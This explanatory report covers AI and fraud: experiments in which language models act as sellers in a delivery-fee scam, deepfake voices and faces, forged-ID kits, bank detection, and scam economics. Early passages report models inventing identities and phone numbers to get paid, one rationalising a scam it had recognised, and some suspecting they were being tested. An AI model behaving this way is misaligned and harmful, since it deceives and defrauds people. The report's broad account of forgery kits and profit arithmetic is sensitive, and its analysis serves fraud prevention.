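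The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real, findable person, but the seller's instructions supplied no name or phone number. Payments fell to 21% of the conversations in which the seller played its part. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still got paid in 19 of its 30 conversations with this buyer, mostly by making up an identity. The buyer paid all 16 times that Kimi K3 gave it an invented phone number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro nearly always agreed to take payment on delivery instead, which defeats the scam without a refusal.

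Squire tested whether models are willing to run a scam, and the answer depends on what they had reason to believe. The instructions never used the word "scam" or mentioned that the furniture would not arrive, so a model could take the job for a pushy but genuine sale, and many apparently did. The best evidence of willingness is the 133 conversations in which the buyer paid after the model had identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. Sonnet accounts for 65 of these. In one, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement seemed legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no means of delivering anything. Among sellers that went ahead, the buyer paid in 48% of conversations where the model had recognized a possible scam, compared with 85% where its readable reasoning showed no sign of this.

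It makes little difference to a scammer whether a model refuses openly fraudulent requests, because the scammer doesn't have to state the purpose. The model will probably complete a request that it cannot distinguish from honest work.

The success rates do not apply to human victims. Since one model played both sides, a high rate could mean a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. In one conversation Muse, as the seller, warned the buyer not to pay before getting the item. Muse, as the buyer, treated the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions and ignored it. The seller then resumed its pitch, and the buyer paid. A person would have been more likely to heed the warning. In about a tenth of the conversations with readable reasoning, the seller suspected it was being tested, which may have made some models look safer than they are.

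### How automated real scams are

These experiments show what AI can do, but not how scammers use it. Scams can involve three levels of automation. With assistance, a person runs the conversation and software suggests or translates the words. With partial automation, software handles a whole stage, such as sending and answering the first messages, and people do the rest. With full autonomy, software runs the scam from choosing targets to collecting the money, and a person only starts it.

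In March 2026 INTERPOL announced that AI agents "can autonomously plan and execute complete fraud campaigns", from reconnaissance to ransom demands. This describes a capability, and the announcement names no gang that has used it. Ransom demands also belong to extortion, where the victim pays out of fear, rather than to scams. According to Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025*, INTERPOL also expects fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because of AI and low barriers to entry, which puts much of AI's effect in the future.

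Eric Huber's Black Hat talk, by contrast, was about software that scam compounds already use. Witts (2026), in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, paraphrases Huber as saying that the tools don't automate attacks, and quotes him as saying that they help a worker by "creating responses that are going to be the most effective". In one app that Huber demonstrated, the worker loads the victim's profile and an invented persona, and the app drafts replies to suit both. The app also has built-in voice cloning. Workers who speak only one or two languages get translation software too.

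At another security conference in March, Huber said of the AI threat, "It's not hype. It's real", as quoted in American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026). His Black Hat talk also received much more alarming coverage. *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026) reported his view that gangs are "aggressively industrializing their scam efforts", and concentrated on software that forges identities. The two accounts are compatible, because software can forge a document by itself.

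Three people who had been forced to work in the compounds described much the same arrangement to Reuters. They said they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write credible answers to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand before he was freed in April 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group, also reports that scammers in the compounds are rapidly adopting easily accessible AI tools. Gressel and colleagues found a little more automation. They cite reports that some operations already use models to make first contact, and they saw automation spreading into early trust-building during the year before they published. Their interviews ended in 2025, so the extent of automation is the part of this account most likely to have changed.

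Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters in 2025 that scammers were using Claude "to make their messaging be more believable", and that AI use was growing throughout the whole cycle of a scam. Anthropic said it had caught scammers using Claude for phishing and banned them. OpenAI said its investigators watch for scammers and cut off their access. Klein seems to be describing assistance at many stages, since a gang can use AI at every step and still have a person running each one.

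However, AI companies can see only part of the problem. A gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did, leaves no record with them. Even on their own services, a scammer's request to translate an affectionate message looks the same as anyone else's. Banned accounts are therefore good evidence that scammers use AI, but a poor guide to how many do or how automated the most advanced gangs have become.

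The strongest claims about automation concern phone farms, which are collections of real phones, or virtual ones rented online. A single operator controls them through software, so that many accounts appear to belong to different people. The security company Human Security bought a kit and took it apart. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, reports that the parts are sold openly, that the software comes with manuals and customer support, and that an AI layer writes the automation scripts and manages conversations with victims. Human Security estimates the running cost at $2,790 a month. It argues that one bot can sustain hundreds of romance scams at once, and that "a subscription and a prompt" can now do work that used to take compounds full of coerced workers.

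Taking a kit apart can show what it could do, but not how many gangs use one this way or whether any of those hundreds of romances end in a payment. Scam centres were still recruiting heavily when Human Security published its findings in July 2026, so subscriptions had evidently not replaced all their workers.

Criminals are at least talking about going further and using AI agents. Dark-web posts about agents rose by more than 450% between June and November 2025, compared with the previous six months, according to a Visa analysis that appears in O'Reilly's *a fraudsters paradise*. But other people were also talking about AI agents in those months, and a post may be a plan, a sales pitch or a complaint that the agents don't work.

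Workers, researchers and AI companies have thoroughly documented that AI assists scammers. There is less evidence of partial automation, and it mostly concerns first contact, along with small trials of parallel chats. None of these sources documents a fully autonomous scam against real victims. The evidence supports a narrower version of the Thomson Reuters Institute's claim about automation, in which AI has taken over much of the writing while people still run the conversations.

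If fully autonomous scams are already operating unnoticed, they are more likely to resemble the delivery-fee scam than a long false romance. The delivery-fee scam takes only a few messages, needs no specialist for the final theft, and steals a sum that many victims would not bother to report. Squire points out that a real version would still need a listing, an account that the site's moderators don't remove, and a way to move the money. Phone farms can help with the accounts, but the money still has to pass through a payment company or a bank.

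## Imitated voices, faces and documents

Someone who doubts a written message supposedly from a chief executive may want to hear or see the sender before paying. AI can now imitate a particular person's voice or face, and it can forge an identity document for someone who doesn't exist. Scammers use the voices and faces to deceive people, and the documents mostly to get past software at a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange.

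### How software copies a voice or a face

Engineers could make one recorded speaker sound like another about 65 years before generative AI, as *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) points out. By 2023, imitating a voice took only a few seconds or minutes of recorded speech, and cheap commercial services would do it for anyone.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes how such services work. One neural network, the encoder, turns the recording into a set of numbers that captures what is distinctive about the voice. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to turn typed text or a recording of someone else talking into synthetic speech in the target's voice, called a voice clone. Typed text is enough for a voicemail message, but in a conversation it is easier to convert speech, because the scammer can talk while the software changes the voice.

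Live face replacement, or face swapping, needs a picture of the target and a video feed of the impostor. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) defines it as replacing one person's facial identity with another's while keeping the expressions and movements. When the impostor smiles, the target's face smiles on the screen. This no longer takes special equipment. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested identity checks against live face swaps and ran everything on one machine with a consumer graphics card.

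Face swaps can fail in several ways. The software replaces the face but leaves the impostor's build and usually the hair, so a poor match looks wrong. The researchers gave each of their six volunteers only target faces of the same gender and ethnic group, because those mismatches break a swap most reliably. Processing the video also adds a delay. A hand in front of the face or a sharp turn of the head can spoil the picture too, at least with weaker tools, because the software loses track of the facial features.

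### Whether people can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month, then tested 604 listeners in two experiments.

In the first, 304 people heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one was a clone. The figure was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just accepting every pair.

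In the second experiment, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer and unscripted ones. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This advice may work less well against a scammer speaking through a voice converter, because converted speech would probably keep the scammer's own pauses and hesitations, whereas the clones in the experiment read from a transcript.

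Newer experiments have produced conflicting results on how well people detect AI imitations. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used recordings of scam calls, some by people and some by AI, and its 22 participants classified only 37.5% correctly. This score is worse than guessing, which means that some clips misled participants, who relied on emotional cues that AI can now reproduce. With only 16 clips, though, a different selection could easily have given a different score. Participants with some education about phishing got 6.4 clips right on average, hardly better than the overall average of 6.0. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people did better than chance with both faces and voices, although skill at one did not carry over to the other.

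Brief practice does not seem to help people recognize synthetic voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices, but the listeners got no better at telling them apart from real ones.

The evidence on video is older and more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did barely better than chance at spotting fake videos of someone talking, and another in which they spotted fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. *Is this real?* came out in January 2026, but the ten-second videos its 1,901 students rated came from a collection that dates from around 2020. These results are weak evidence of how well people would spot a live face swap on a video call in late 2026. The software has improved, but a live swap is harder to produce than a recording, and the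 viewer can ask the caller to move.

### From the laboratory to an urgent call

Laboratory scores probably overstate how well people would detect a cloned voice on a real call. Participants can give the listening task their full attention, and Barrington and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. Half the clips in their second experiment were fake, whereas almost all everyday calls come from real people, so people have little reason to listen for a clone. A scammer also distracts the listener, for example with news of an accident or a deal that closes today.

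*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment in which about 1,000 people watched a deepfake of a witness. Those who had received a warning rated the video as much more likely to be fake than those who had not. This shows that the warning made people more suspicious, but not that it made them better at detecting fakes, since it might also make them doubt a genuine video. A person who answers a call from a cloned voice has had no such warning.

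People may be better at detecting clones of familiar voices than most experiments suggest, because those experiments use the voices of strangers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people have a much clearer idea of how a partner or close friend sounds. How far this familiarity protects people is unclear, and it did not protect an Italian bank chairman who received a call from a business acquaintance's cloned voice in 2026.

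### Arup and Fideuram

The best-known corporate case involved Arup, a British engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. In mid-January 2024, a finance worker in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post. The worker was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported, but then joined a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was an imitation. The scammers had used public video and audio of the people they impersonated, according to a police superintendent quoted in Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

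Over a week, the worker made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts. Dezeen reported that the fraud was discovered when the worker raised the matter with headquarters. Arup later confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The Hong Kong police said they had not seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme before.

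The deepfake seems to have mattered a great deal, because the written message had made the worker suspicious and the video call overcame that suspicion. The scam still depended on secrecy, since one call to headquarters that week would probably have stopped it.

The Italian case involved more money and simpler technology. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows an account in Corriere della Sera, the request was plausible because the sender blamed technical problems for Intesa's inability to act itself and the sum was normal for a deal of that kind. Molesini next received a phone call in the voice of the head of a law firm's Italian branch, whom he knew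 personally. Emails that seemed to come from the firm then supplied the account details.

Molesini had the finance department send €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), they recovered about €53 million, but about €36 million is still missing after passing through many accounts and into cryptocurrency. These rounded figures leave about €6 million unexplained. In an earlier case Reuters describes, scammers imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered.

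In both large cases, scammers used AI for one step of an old scheme in which a fake boss asks for an urgent and confidential payment. In an American indictment from November 2026, prosecutors allege the same scheme on a larger scale, in which three people targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half and stole about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The group allegedly used AI to copy chief executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, on calls to accounting staff.

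Much of the alleged scam still consisted of people playing roles. After the call from the "chief executive", the employee had to speak to a lawyer, played by a defendant using a handwritten script. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* reports that if an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer was to answer that the boss had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet, which left the employee with no colleague to consult. At a New York investment bank, from which the group sought about $2.85 million, an employee approved a transfer, but the back office stopped it.

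If the allegations are true, the group worked at high volume and divided the labour, two features of an industrialized scam. There is much less sign of automation, since people still handled the conversations. The cloned voice probably raised the success rate, but no one has published how often the same approach worked without it.

### Invented customers

Forged documents are closer to mass production. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must verify their customers' identities, and many now do so remotely. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. The applicant then records a short video or moves their head for a "liveness" check, which is meant to show that the camera is filming a living person rather than a photograph.

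In his Black Hat talk, Eric Huber also demonstrated a kit that Nigerian scam rings use against these checks. The user supplies a photograph and some stolen personal data, Seals reports. The software produces a picture of a passport for an invented person, then a video of that person moving their head, which it can present as a live feed from a phone. Newer versions are tailored to particular exchanges and payment companies, and can generate more evidence when a checker asks for it, such as a picture of the invented customer holding the passport.

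Axios' *Dark web AI defeats human verification on crypto exchanges* (2024) described a similar tool two years earlier and explained that launderers constantly need new accounts because exchanges keep closing their old ones. The trade has grown to meet that demand. According to American Banker, sellers on the messaging app Telegram offer forged documents, stolen data, AI tools and courses, and kits cost about $300.

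Cheap, standard tools that automate forgery fit the Thomson Reuters Institute's claim about as well as anything in this field, but how often they succeed is less clear. Huber's demonstration shows that a kit can produce convincing material, but sellers' promises are poor evidence of how well the tools work, because some sellers cheat their customers. Biometric Update reports that listings for passports priced above $2,500 are often scams aimed at other criminals.

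Prices in the same article suggest that the checks still stop many attempts. A cryptocurrency account that has already passed verification sells for $200 to $400, almost ten times the price of raw identity data. If a $300 kit worked reliably, it would pay for itself after one or two accounts, and competition between its buyers should push the price of accounts down towards the cost of the data. Part of the difference, though, has to cover the seller's time and risk.

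### How well software detects fakes

Developers train detectors on real and fake examples to recognize the statistical traces that known generators leave. Because a new generator may leave different traces, detectors tend to be less accurate on fakes from systems that were not in their training data. A high score on an old test set can therefore be misleading.

The basic deepfakes in the kit from Black Hat became less successful as companies adopted AI-based defences, according to Seals, and the kit's makers responded with the newer versions. Nobody has published a success rate for the updated kit.

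Detecting synthetic voices raises problems that do not arise with fake images and videos. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, attribute this to the complexity of speech sounds, rhythm and hearing. Barrington and colleagues note that forensic software can outperform human listeners on some characteristics, but typically works after the event, when the victim of a phone scam may already have paid.

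A detector that ran during calls would also need to be extremely accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one call in 10,000 involves a cloned voice and the detector is right 99% of the time. In a million calls, it would catch 99 of the 100 clones but also flag about 10,000 genuine callers, so people would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

Some researchers are looking for signs of a fake that do not depend on which tool made it. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes software that estimates where on the impostor's screen the fake face is looking, and relies on the defender knowing what that screen shows. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested interactive liveness checks, which instead ask the person to do something that a face swap might handle badly. The test was small, with two face-swap tools and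 volunteers from one broad ethnic group, so its results may not hold for other faces or newer tools.

Independent evidence about commercial detectors may improve. In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security extended its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). Until results are available, buyers have to rely heavily on what sellers report about their own products.

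### How common deepfakes are in scams

Few cases are well documented, and most of those involve companies and large sums. The evidence for them varies. Arup confirmed that the voices and images in its case were fake. In the Fideuram case, the claim that AI cloned the lawyer's voice comes from unnamed sources and a newspaper's reconstruction, and the American case is still only an indictment. Journalists are also more likely to report dramatic losses, so the famous cases are a poor guide to the average scam.

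Victims' suspicions are even weaker evidence. Someone who heard what sounded like a relative on the phone may have heard a clone, or an actor on a bad line. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study often misjudged both real and cloned voices, even though they were calm and paying attention. Victims could therefore be overreporting or underreporting AI voices, and official counts of AI-related complaints have the same weakness.

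Companies that sell detection publish much more precise figures. The *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from Shufti, which sells identity verification, puts identity fraud at 22.49% of cryptocurrency verifications in the first half of 2026. That figure covers identity fraud in general, so it doesn't show how many cases involved AI. It can also exaggerate the number of criminals, because one person who tries 50 times can count as 50 cases.

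Deepfakes are also of limited use to most scammers. Many of the scams in Gallup's survey began with a purchase on a website, where the victim may never hear or see anyone. Others began with a phone call, but a caller who claims to work for a bank does not need to clone a voice, because the customer does not know what the bank's employees sound like. Cloning helps only when the victim knows the voice, as with a relative, a boss or a celebrity. Romance-baiting is different because the victim may want to see the invented partner on video, but scam centres were still advertising for real models in October 2026.

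## Moving the money past bank checks

A scammer who has persuaded someone to pay still has to get the money out of the bank and out of reach before anyone can freeze it. Bank software can examine this stage directly, unlike the conversation that led to the payment.

### One payment, from login to cash

Suppose a British customer has agreed to put £5,000 into an investment that doesn't exist. She logs in to her bank's app as usual, at home on her own phone, and enters the account details the scammer gave her. The bank compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account, a check called confirmation of payee. Software then scores the payment for risk. If the score is low enough, the bank sends the money through Faster Payments, the British system for instant transfers. It normally arrives within seconds, at any hour of any day, according to Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment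 statistics 2025* (2026).

The receiving account is a mule account. Whoever controls it quickly splits the money and forwards it to more accounts, often at other banks, so that each bank sees only part of the route. Someone then uses the money to buy cryptocurrency at an exchange or from an informal dealer who asks for no identification. After several transfers between crypto wallets, a launderer sells the cryptocurrency for ordinary money and withdraws it. RUSI, a British security think tank, points out that online gambling is another route.

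Sometimes the victim converts the money herself, by sending it to an account in her own name at a crypto exchange and then passing it to the scammer. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) calls the first step a "me-to-me" transaction. British payment firms have disagreed about whether some claims count as scams, which depends on when the customer lost control of the money. In the United States, scammers often send older victims to crypto ATMs, which turn cash into cryptocurrency, according to *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026). Burns Koven works for Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency.

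### When every check passes

Banks check a customer's device, location and password to catch impostors. A thief with a stolen password will probably log in from an unfamiliar phone in an unfamiliar place, and the bank can ask for more proof. In a scam, the person logging in is the customer, so the login passes every check. Butler calls this the "all green" problem, and Michal Tresner of ThreatMark told her that it may be the hardest problem for banks in 2026.

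British banks call scam payments authorised push payment (APP) fraud, as opposed to unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment. Authorised fraud can involve coercion as well as deception, according to *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026).

Butler also wrote that the biggest losses often happen in correctly authenticated sessions, and British figures broadly support this. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body UK Finance, shows that authorised fraud made up 6% of cases in 2025 but 45% of the money lost. The average loss was about £2,300 per authorised case and £180 per unauthorised one.

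Losses from criminals breaking into online, mobile and telephone banking fell by 27% in 2025, while losses from authorised fraud rose by 19%. One plausible reason is that better security has made it harder to break into accounts than to persuade their owners. AI may have made persuasion easier, but it did not create the problem of scam payments passing every bank check, which would also happen if the scammer used a printed script.

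Confirmation of payee can catch some of these scams. It works best when the customer means to pay a real solicitor or builder and a criminal has swapped the account number, because the names may not match. Scams that redirect a payment in this way, or impersonate a bank, a boss or the police, fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. UK Finance thinks payee checks and warnings are less useful against investment scams, because a customer who believes in the investment is likely to go ahead anyway. The check will also find a matching name if she is sending money to her own account at an exchange.

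### Signs of manipulation

Since the customer is genuine, banks look for signs that someone is directing her. Sara Seguin of Alloy, a company that sells fraud checks, suggested to Butler that hesitation just before a transfer might be one. An app can record how long a customer pauses and compare this with her pauses before previous payments. But people also hesitate over honest payments, especially large ones, and Butler's article includes no measurement of how well hesitation distinguishes scam payments from honest ones.

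A phone call during the payment is probably a stronger sign of a scam, because scammers who pose as bank staff often stay on the line. British mobile networks can now send banks real-time data through a scheme called Scams Signal. UK Finance describes the scheme as evidence that sharing data between industries works, but doesn't give the number of scams it has stopped. The scheme would miss a scammer who sends instructions by text message.

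A payment may look unusual if the payee is new or the amount is large for that customer. Scammers can avoid this by starting with small payments. British victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, and victims of investment scams made nearly four. By the later payments, the payee is no longer new, and larger amounts may look normal for that customer.

Banks can also examine the receiving account. A mule account may collect money from many unconnected people and pass it on within minutes, which few ordinary customers do. The victim's bank usually can't see this because the account is at another bank. British banks therefore share a platform on which the victim's bank can open a case and alert the banks that received the money, so they can try to freeze it. This works only if someone notices the scam in time, but a shared warning about the mule account can still protect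 the next victim.

Most cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record, which helps investigators. Burns Koven says one payment to a scam can lead them to hundreds of other victims' payments. She therefore recommends checking whether the destination is a likely scam, rather than relying only on the customer's behaviour. This method depends on someone having already linked the wallet to a scam, and the record does not include the owner's name.

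### Why most alerts are wrong

Payment checks, like detectors of cloned voices, can produce mostly false alarms because scams are so rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 payments are scams, and that a detector catches 80% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments. It would flag 80 scams and about 5,000 honest payments. Only about 1.6% of its alerts would be right, so bank staff would have to check more than 60 flagged payments for each scam they found.

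The assumed rate of scams is realistic. UK Finance counted 486,050 scam payments through Faster Payments in 2025, and Pay.UK counted 4.74 billion single immediate payments, the type people usually make in an app, so about 103 per million were scams. The true rate is somewhat higher, because some victims never tell their bank.

Small changes to the detector have very different effects:

| Illustrative detector | Scams flagged | Honest payments flagged | Alerts that are scams |
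|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 100 | about 5,000 | 2.0% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
| First detector plus a second signal | 40 | about 50 | 44% |

Catching every scam hardly makes the alerts more reliable, while cutting false alarms by nine-tenths makes them almost nine times as reliable. In the last row, the bank acts only if another bank has also reported the receiving account, which is assumed to be true of half the flagged scams and 1% of the flagged honest payments. Nearly half the alerts are then right, but the bank lets through 60 of the 100 scams.

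British customers make about 13 million single immediate payments a day. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them would interrupt about 65,000 legitimate payments daily. If staff spent ten minutes on each, the banks would need about 1,350 people working eight-hour shifts every day to handle the false alarms alone.

Banks can reduce the cost of false alarms by matching the response to the risk, for example with an on-screen warning for most alerts and a phone call for the worst. But an investor who believes the scam is more likely to ignore an on-screen warning than a phone call. Banks that have to refund victims also have more reason to accept false alarms. Burns Koven told the Senate committee that American firms hesitate to restrict what customers do with their own money, and asked regulators for guidance on when firms should step in.

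### How well detection works

The best-known British figure for prevention covers only unauthorised fraud, so it leaves out scams in the strict sense. UK Finance reports that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. It gives no equivalent figure for authorised payments, perhaps because the all-green problem also makes it hard for a bank to tell whether a cancelled payment would have been a scam.

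BioCatch, which sells behavioural detection to banks, co-wrote a foreword to the same report. BioCatch's data from nine British institutions show a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025, while UK Finance's confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by 7%. The banks may have stopped far more scams, or BioCatch's software may have become more sensitive. The foreword also claims that prevented losses are outpacing criminals' gains, but the £1.68 billion figure cannot show that this is true for scams.

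British banks and other firms shared more than 929,000 intelligence records through UK Finance in 2025. The savings associated with this sharing were £4.9 million, or about £5 per record, which is less than 1% of the amount lost to authorised fraud. UK Finance also recorded the disruption of 12,438 money mules.

Bank staff who can see the customer have done better. Under the Banking Protocol scheme, branch employees learn to recognize possible victims and call the police. In April 2025, one employee became suspicious when two customers who had already paid roofers £16,000 came back for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, more than the £35.8 million that victims of authorised fraud sent from branches. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the scheme also covers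 cash withdrawals. But very few scam payments go through branches, and 79% of all scam payments in 2025 went through mobile banking.

The most careful test of shared detection was the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, carried out with the Bank of England. It used a year of artificial data, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts across eight banks, to which researchers added 2,000 money-laundering schemes. In some schemes, many accounts paid into one, while in others the money spread out from a single account or passed through several accounts and back to the first.

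Banks working alone found 44% of the criminal accounts. The operator of the payment system, which could see transfers between all the banks but knew little about the customers, found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. For types of scheme the software had not seen before, adding the scores raised the banks' rate from 33% to 41%. The software flagged the same number of accounts each time, so catching more criminal accounts also meant fewer false alarms.

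In Hertha, about one account in a hundred was criminal, so false alarms were much less of a problem than in a search for one scam among 10,000 payments. Of the 500 accounts that the operator's model ranked riskiest, only 5% were innocent. When the model flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the criminal ones, 73% of its alerts were wrong. This suggests that looking for mule accounts may be more practical than judging each victim's payment. It is uncertain whether the result would hold for real banks, because experts designed the laundering schemes and real launderers may behave differently.

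An earlier project, Aurora, reported much larger gains. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, it detected up to three times as much laundering and produced up to 80% fewer false positives. Aurora's baseline was banks that worked separately and used fixed rules, while the banks in Hertha already had machine learning. Much of Aurora's improvement may therefore have come from better software rather than from sharing data.

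Hertha also showed that detectors need examples of past crimes. Software that only looked for unusual activity found 6% of the criminal accounts, compared with 39% for software trained on known cases. Banks can therefore use the scams that victims report to train their software, but when nobody reports a scam, the software learns to treat the payment as legitimate.

### What AI adds, and who still moves the money

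At this stage, AI helps criminals most clearly with opening accounts under invented identities. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that a deepfake attempt costs about $20 and beats standard checks 58% of the time. Verified crypto accounts sell for much more than $20, however, which suggests that many checks are harder to beat.

Launderers can also get past the identity check by recruiting a real person. Seguin told Butler that someone may open an account for seemingly normal reasons, such as receiving wages, and only later use it for fraud. That person's passport and face are genuine, so the receiving account also passes its checks without the use of AI.

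Chainalysis describes this trade in a chapter that Asia Times reprinted. Brokers on Telegram advertise for people willing to rent out their bank accounts, and warn them in the advertisements that they will bear all the legal consequences. Other groups, known as motorcades, move the money through networks of mules. They withdraw cash from ATMs, convert it to cryptocurrency and sometimes meet customers in person.

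Much of this work is still manual. One group warned in its advertisement that same-day jobs depended on whether mules were available, and that long-distance trips cost an extra 30,000 yuan (about $4,220). By contrast, services that sell stolen cryptocurrency at a discount have largely automated the exchange. The customer only enters an amount and a destination. In late 2025, these services cleared very large transfers in 1.6 minutes on average. They handled their first $1 billion in 236 days, compared with 1,277 days for the mule networks. These figures are strong evidence of automation, but ordinary software can swap currencies, and nothing Chainalysis describes requires AI.

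Laundering has grown for other reasons too. Chainalysis estimates that criminals of all kinds laundered at least $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Tom Keatinge of RUSI attributes the rapid rise of Chinese-language laundering networks to China's limits on taking money abroad. Wealthy people who want to evade the limits supply the networks with cash, and the networks match them with criminals who have money to launder.

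The size of these networks is uncertain. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* quotes an estimate of just over $16 billion from Chainalysis and one of more than $100 billion from its competitor TRM. This is partly because investigators can see wallets but often cannot tell who owns them, as Insurance Journal notes.

Wesselink and colleagues imagine that thousands of AI agents could eventually ask each victim for a differently structured transfer, learn which payments the banks stop, and share the results. In June 2026 they wrote that models "cannot do this quite yet", but they expected agents to be able to run whole scams within about two years. Models have improved since then, so it may happen sooner. However, Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (2026), which covers payments that customers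 make through third-party apps, reports that in firms' experience fraud is becoming more sophisticated "rather than changing fundamentally".

Agents that learned to avoid detection would still need accounts to receive the money. Banks close mule accounts when they find them, so a gang that made more successful transfers would also use up its accounts faster. It would then have to recruit more people, unless it could reliably open new accounts with forged identities.

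## Whether AI makes scams more profitable

Mules, software and staff all cost money, so a scam that AI makes easier to run does not necessarily make more money. A simple model separates the costs that AI can cut from the ones it leaves alone:

Profit = N × (r × s × v − c − r × h) − F

A scammer contacts N people, and a share r of them reply. A share s of the repliers pay, and the scammer keeps an average of v from each payer after bank recoveries and the launderers' fee. Each contact costs c. Each conversation costs h, which covers staff time and any software that replaces it. Fixed costs, such as those of a fake website and the accounts behind it, total F.

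The table works through a small scam twice, with invented numbers:

| Term | Human staff | Mostly automated |
|---|---|---|
| N, people contacted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| r, share who reply | 2% | 2% |
| s, share of repliers who pay | 2% | 2% |
| v, average sum kept | $200 | $200 |
| c, cost of one contact | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| h, cost of one conversation | $5 | $0.50 |
| F, fixed cost | $2,000 | $3,000 |
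| Profit | −$5,000 | $3,000 |

In both versions, 2,000 people reply, 40 of them pay, and the scammer keeps $8,000. Contacting everyone costs $1,000. With human staff, the conversations cost another $10,000, so the scam loses money. Automation cuts the cost of the conversations to $1,000, and the scam makes a profit even though its fixed cost is higher and the same number of people pay.

The cost of conversation matters most while people do the talking. A 10% cut in h saves the staffed scam $1,000, whereas a 10% rise in s or v brings in $800. Once software does most of the talking, another 10% cut in h saves only $100, while a 10% rise in s or v still brings in $800. Each reply brings in $4 on average, so the scam loses $1 per reply when a staffed conversation costs $5 and makes $3.50 when software lowers that cost to 50 cents.

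A reply is therefore worth answering only if s × v is greater than h, and the total margin on replies must cover the other costs. With a fixed cost of $3,000, this scam becomes profitable when the average conversation costs less than $2. The software can also be less persuasive than the staff, because at 50 cents a conversation the scam would break even if only 1.25% of repliers paid instead of 2%.

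### What a conversation costs

An AI conversation can cost much less than 50 cents. Squire spent at most $18 on 1,200 simulated chats about free furniture, or 1.5 cents each, including both the AI buyer and the AI seller. At that price, a scammer who collected a $35 delivery fee would cover the cost of the conversations if about one in 2,300 people who replied paid. Most real buyers could be far warier than the simulated ones and the conversations would still pay for themselves. The listings, accounts and laundering would cost extra.

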